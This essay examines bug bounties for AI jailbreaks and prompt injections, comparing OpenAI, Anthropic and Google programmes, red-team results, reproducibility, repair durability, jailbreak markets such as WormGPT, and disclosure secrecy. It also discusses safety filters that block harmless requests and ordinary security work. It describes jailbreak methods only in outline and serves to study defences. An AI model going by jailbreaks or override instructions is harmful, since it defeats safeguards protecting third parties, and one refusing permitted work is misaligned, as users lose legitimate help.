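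A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user is the attacker, and any victim is someone outside the conversation. The company that runs the model can retrain it or add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a private copy that the company can't fix.

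### What the companies pay for

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, including prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent. To qualify, a prompt injection must work at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for the ones it cares most about, those related to biological weapons, through a private programme.

That programme targets universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its forbidden biology questions with a single prompt. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent.

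Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also focuses on biology. It gives participants a set of harmful questions and free access to a model with the company's current classifiers, and pays more for detailed and accurate answers. The top reward has risen from $15,000 in an early round to $25,000 in a later one and $35,000 now. In summer 2026 Anthropic added a programme for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model.

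Google pays for reports of AI flaws that harm other users, which can include prompt injections, but it does not pay for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search. Bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

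| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's model safety bounty | Google's AI bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Attacks that harm other users |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| What finders may publish | Non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers and findings | Only that the programme exists and that they took part, unless Anthropic agrees to more | The flaw, after reasonable notice |

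*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so the harm to users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

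These are good reasons not to reward every jailbreak, but they are weaker objections to the OpenAI and Anthropic programs, which pay a few vetted people for a rare result on a fixed set of questions. This narrow scope also avoids the problem that worries Moussouris, high prices for common flaws. Even OpenAI's $50,000 reward is 2.5% of Apple's top reward for an iPhone exploit chain.

### What paid testers have found

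Results vary greatly with who is testing. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to win up to $15,000 in Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, but that version of the classifiers also blocked many harmless requests, and Anthropic had to loosen it.

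Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration model in February 2025, a contest described in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In about a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

By January 2026 Anthropic's improved defences had withstood 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, an American security think tank. The following month the British government's AI Security Institute published a much stronger method of attack. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

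GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's model had different defences, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, an unclaimed bounty may mean only that the most capable attackers didn't take part. A company that wants to know how well its safeguards would withstand an attack by a government should hire a team as good as a government's, and use the bounty to find attacks that team doesn't think of.

Google's programme has grown quickly without paying for jailbreaks. In its first year it received more than 140 reports about generative AI products and paid just over $50,000. About one report in six led to a change in a product, similar to the rate in Google's other bounties. In 2025 Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws, heise online reports. Nearly half of that, over $400,000, went to invited researchers at one event in Tokyo, who filed more than 70 reports and earned an average of roughly $5,700 for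 each.

### Judging whether a jailbreak is real and serious

Bounty programmes need to reproduce a flaw before they pay for it, and a model can respond differently to the same input each time. If a jailbreak works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

OpenAI's threshold for prompt injections has a practical advantage, because five attempts are enough to reproduce an attack that works half the time. All five would fail only 3% of the time. If an attack works once in a hundred tries, a hundred attempts will all fail 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to bring that down to 5%. Brown and Jaycox, describing this difficulty from inside Google, write that staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or they need to keep trying.

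An attacker can automate 300 attempts, so an attack that rarely works still matters. A programme could ask finders for a success rate measured over many attempts, and make the same number of attempts itself.

People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Another disputed finding led to the US export controls of 12 June. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it responded to the controls by switching off Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 for everyone.

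Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. According to Kahn (2026), Moussouris, who read the government's report at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her, also thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. But she found the technique easy to use.

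Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and the score depends on:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of task it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

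A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero overall, whatever its other qualities. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, because no other tool could find it, but would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be a poor basis for setting bounties. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work, and that its finder has kept secret, gets no points for being easy to learn of. The finder could raise its score by publishing it. Bounties should reward finders for keeping jailbreaks secret, so a programme that used the scale to set rewards would have to leave out the points for being easy to learn of.

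### What a fix achieves

Companies can fix flaws much faster in a model they run themselves than in most software. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report and had it ready by 30 June, eighteen days after the government's order. A browser fix can take months to reach users, but they did not have to install anything to get this one. The company can also search its records for misuse, whereas the maker of a browser may never see an exploit being used.

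A repair may, however, block one technique and leave similar ones working. Anthropic's new classifier stops more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but this figure does not cover unreported techniques. Repairs may also not last. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a summary of an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. He later tried one again with the same prompts, and says it still worked and that Anthropic did not reply to his messages. This is one person's account, but Brown and Jaycox also mention that flaws can disappear and come back as a model's training changes.

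The AI security firm 0DIN pays people for jailbreaks they find and tests its whole collection against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them still worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5.

The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic switched the model off before 0DIN had finished. 0DIN also sells a scanner for such flaws, so it gains from finding them. Even so, the fall from 130 to 11 suggests that safeguards can block many known jailbreaks at once, which is the closest this field comes to depleting the supply of flaws.

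An attacker needs only one that works. A repair prevents harm of roughly

*z* × (*U* − *A*)

where *U* is the harm the attacker could do with the jailbroken model, *A* is the harm they could do with the best alternative, and *z* is the chance that the repair leaves them with no other jailbreak. Suppose an attacker knows 11 jailbreaks and the company has a 90% chance of blocking each one. If those chances are independent, the company blocks them all only 31% of the time. With 130 jailbreaks, the chance is about one in a million. A classifier that recognises dangerous answers, however the user obtained them, does better than this because it can defeat many jailbreaks together.

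The alternatives available to attackers matter just as much. If Anthropic's tests were right, *U* − *A* was close to zero for the technique Amazon found. One of the models that could do the same work was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. A malicious user with a copy of such a model can remove its safeguards instead of jailbreaking it. Paying for jailbreaks therefore does the most good for models that are well ahead of any downloadable model, and in the subjects where they are ahead.

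### What stronger filters cost

Companies can block more jailbreaks by blocking more of everything. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 99 of those but also stops 1% of the rest. It will turn away about 10,000 harmless requests a day. (These figures are invented.)

Anthropic accepted this kind of drawback with Fable 5. It deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and its fix after the Amazon report made them interrupt ordinary programming more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that did the opposite for biology, cutting the number of biology questions the system passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The filter had evidently been catching many ordinary health questions.

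Filters against hacking also get in the way of ordinary bug bounties. Anthropic aims to block activities including penetration testing, exploit development and bug bounty work in Fable 5 until it can better tell who is asking. A finder who wants to report a flaw in somebody's browser may therefore need another model. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the Amazon technique worked because the requests were defensive, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Fixing a jailbreak often takes away something users want, which a good repair in ordinary software rarely does, so a company may reasonably pay for a jailbreak report and then leave the jailbreak open.

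### Whether anyone buys jailbreaks

There is little public evidence of a trade in jailbreaks. No price list for them like Crowdfense's for phone exploits has become public, nor has any government contract to buy them. The clearest case of an outside buyer is 0DIN, whose business resembles the Zero Day Initiative's. 0DIN pays finders according to severity and uses their discoveries in a product that helps companies test their models.

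Criminals sell access to chatbots without safeguards. The best-known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 at about €60 to €100 a month. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later services with the same name and found that they ran on models from xAI and Mistral, with instructions that overrode the models' safeguards. Customers pay for convenience, and the seller can swap in another jailbreak when one stops working. At €100 a month, a seller needs about 500 monthly payments to match OpenAI's top reward.

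Single jailbreaks are unlikely to sell for as much as phone exploits. The company that runs the model can see a jailbreak in its records and block it for every user on the same day. Buyers can't count on exclusivity either, because a jailbreak is often text that the seller can pass on to anybody. Buyers with modest aims can use an open model instead. But if a company's best model could do something very dangerous that no open model could, a state or a rich criminal group might pay a great deal for a reliable way past its safeguards.

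For now, most people who find a jailbreak and don't report it probably publish it or keep it to themselves. According to Hall, the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published one for Fable 5 within days of its release. Bounties for jailbreaks therefore serve mainly to recruit skilled testers and discourage publication, and do little to draw sellers away from other buyers.

### Paying for silence

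The companies care enough about publication to require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal any jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google, by contrast, buys "bugs, not silence" through its own bounties. Finders may publish a flaw after giving Google reasonable time to fix it.

Secrecy is easier to defend for biology jailbreaks than for most flaws. Anyone can copy a published prompt, a slightly different version may work after the repair, and the answers could help someone make a weapon. But a permanent ban on publishing stops outsiders from checking whether a repair worked. The researcher who found that a "resolved" jailbreak still worked could tell the public, whereas under the terms of Anthropic's bounty he would have needed the company's permission.

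Secrecy does more damage when a flaw affects several companies. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two techniques that each worked on several AI services. A finder who sells such a jailbreak to Anthropic cannot warn OpenAI unless Anthropic agrees. Anthropic could warn OpenAI itself, but the bounty's terms don't require it to.

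### Safe harbour and shared reporting

Researchers who test models outside a bounty risk being sued and losing their accounts, because their tests look like misuse. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they do safety research in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. To keep real attackers from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend.

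*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, added a plan for reporting flaws. Finders would describe flaws on a standard form, so that companies could reproduce and sort them more easily. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and give finders safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw, and to others affected by it.

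Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues. OpenAI widened its legal promise to cover academic research on model safety after seeing a draft, though some doubt remained about what the promise protected. Google's rules on prohibited uses make exceptions for scientific and educational work. Anthropic gives bounty participants free test access, which is much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted for researchers in general, but the company chooses who gets access, what they may test and what they may publish.

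The companies have some reason to be cautious, because people seeking help with a weapon could take advantage of a promise not to suspend anyone who claims to be a researcher. A company can't easily tell these people from real researchers by their prompts. This supports checking who researchers are before giving them access to the most dangerous subjects. It is a poor reason to choose only researchers who will give up the right to publish, and it hardly applies to tests for bias or leaks of private data.

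Shared reporting has moved further between companies and governments than for outside researchers. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks to the US government and to take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that a presidential order had set up in June. CNAS recommends going further by having the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, receive reports of jailbreaks. The two agencies would test each jailbreak on models from across the industry, judge its severity and decide when it could be made public.

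That would solve the problem of a finder who can warn only one company. But the NSA also keeps software flaws for its own use, and it might want to keep a jailbreak for a foreign company's model. Some finders, especially outside the US, would hesitate to report to it. A centre like CERT/CC, which already passes flaw reports between finders and makers, would be easier to trust, and companies that share a flaw could split the cost of the reward.
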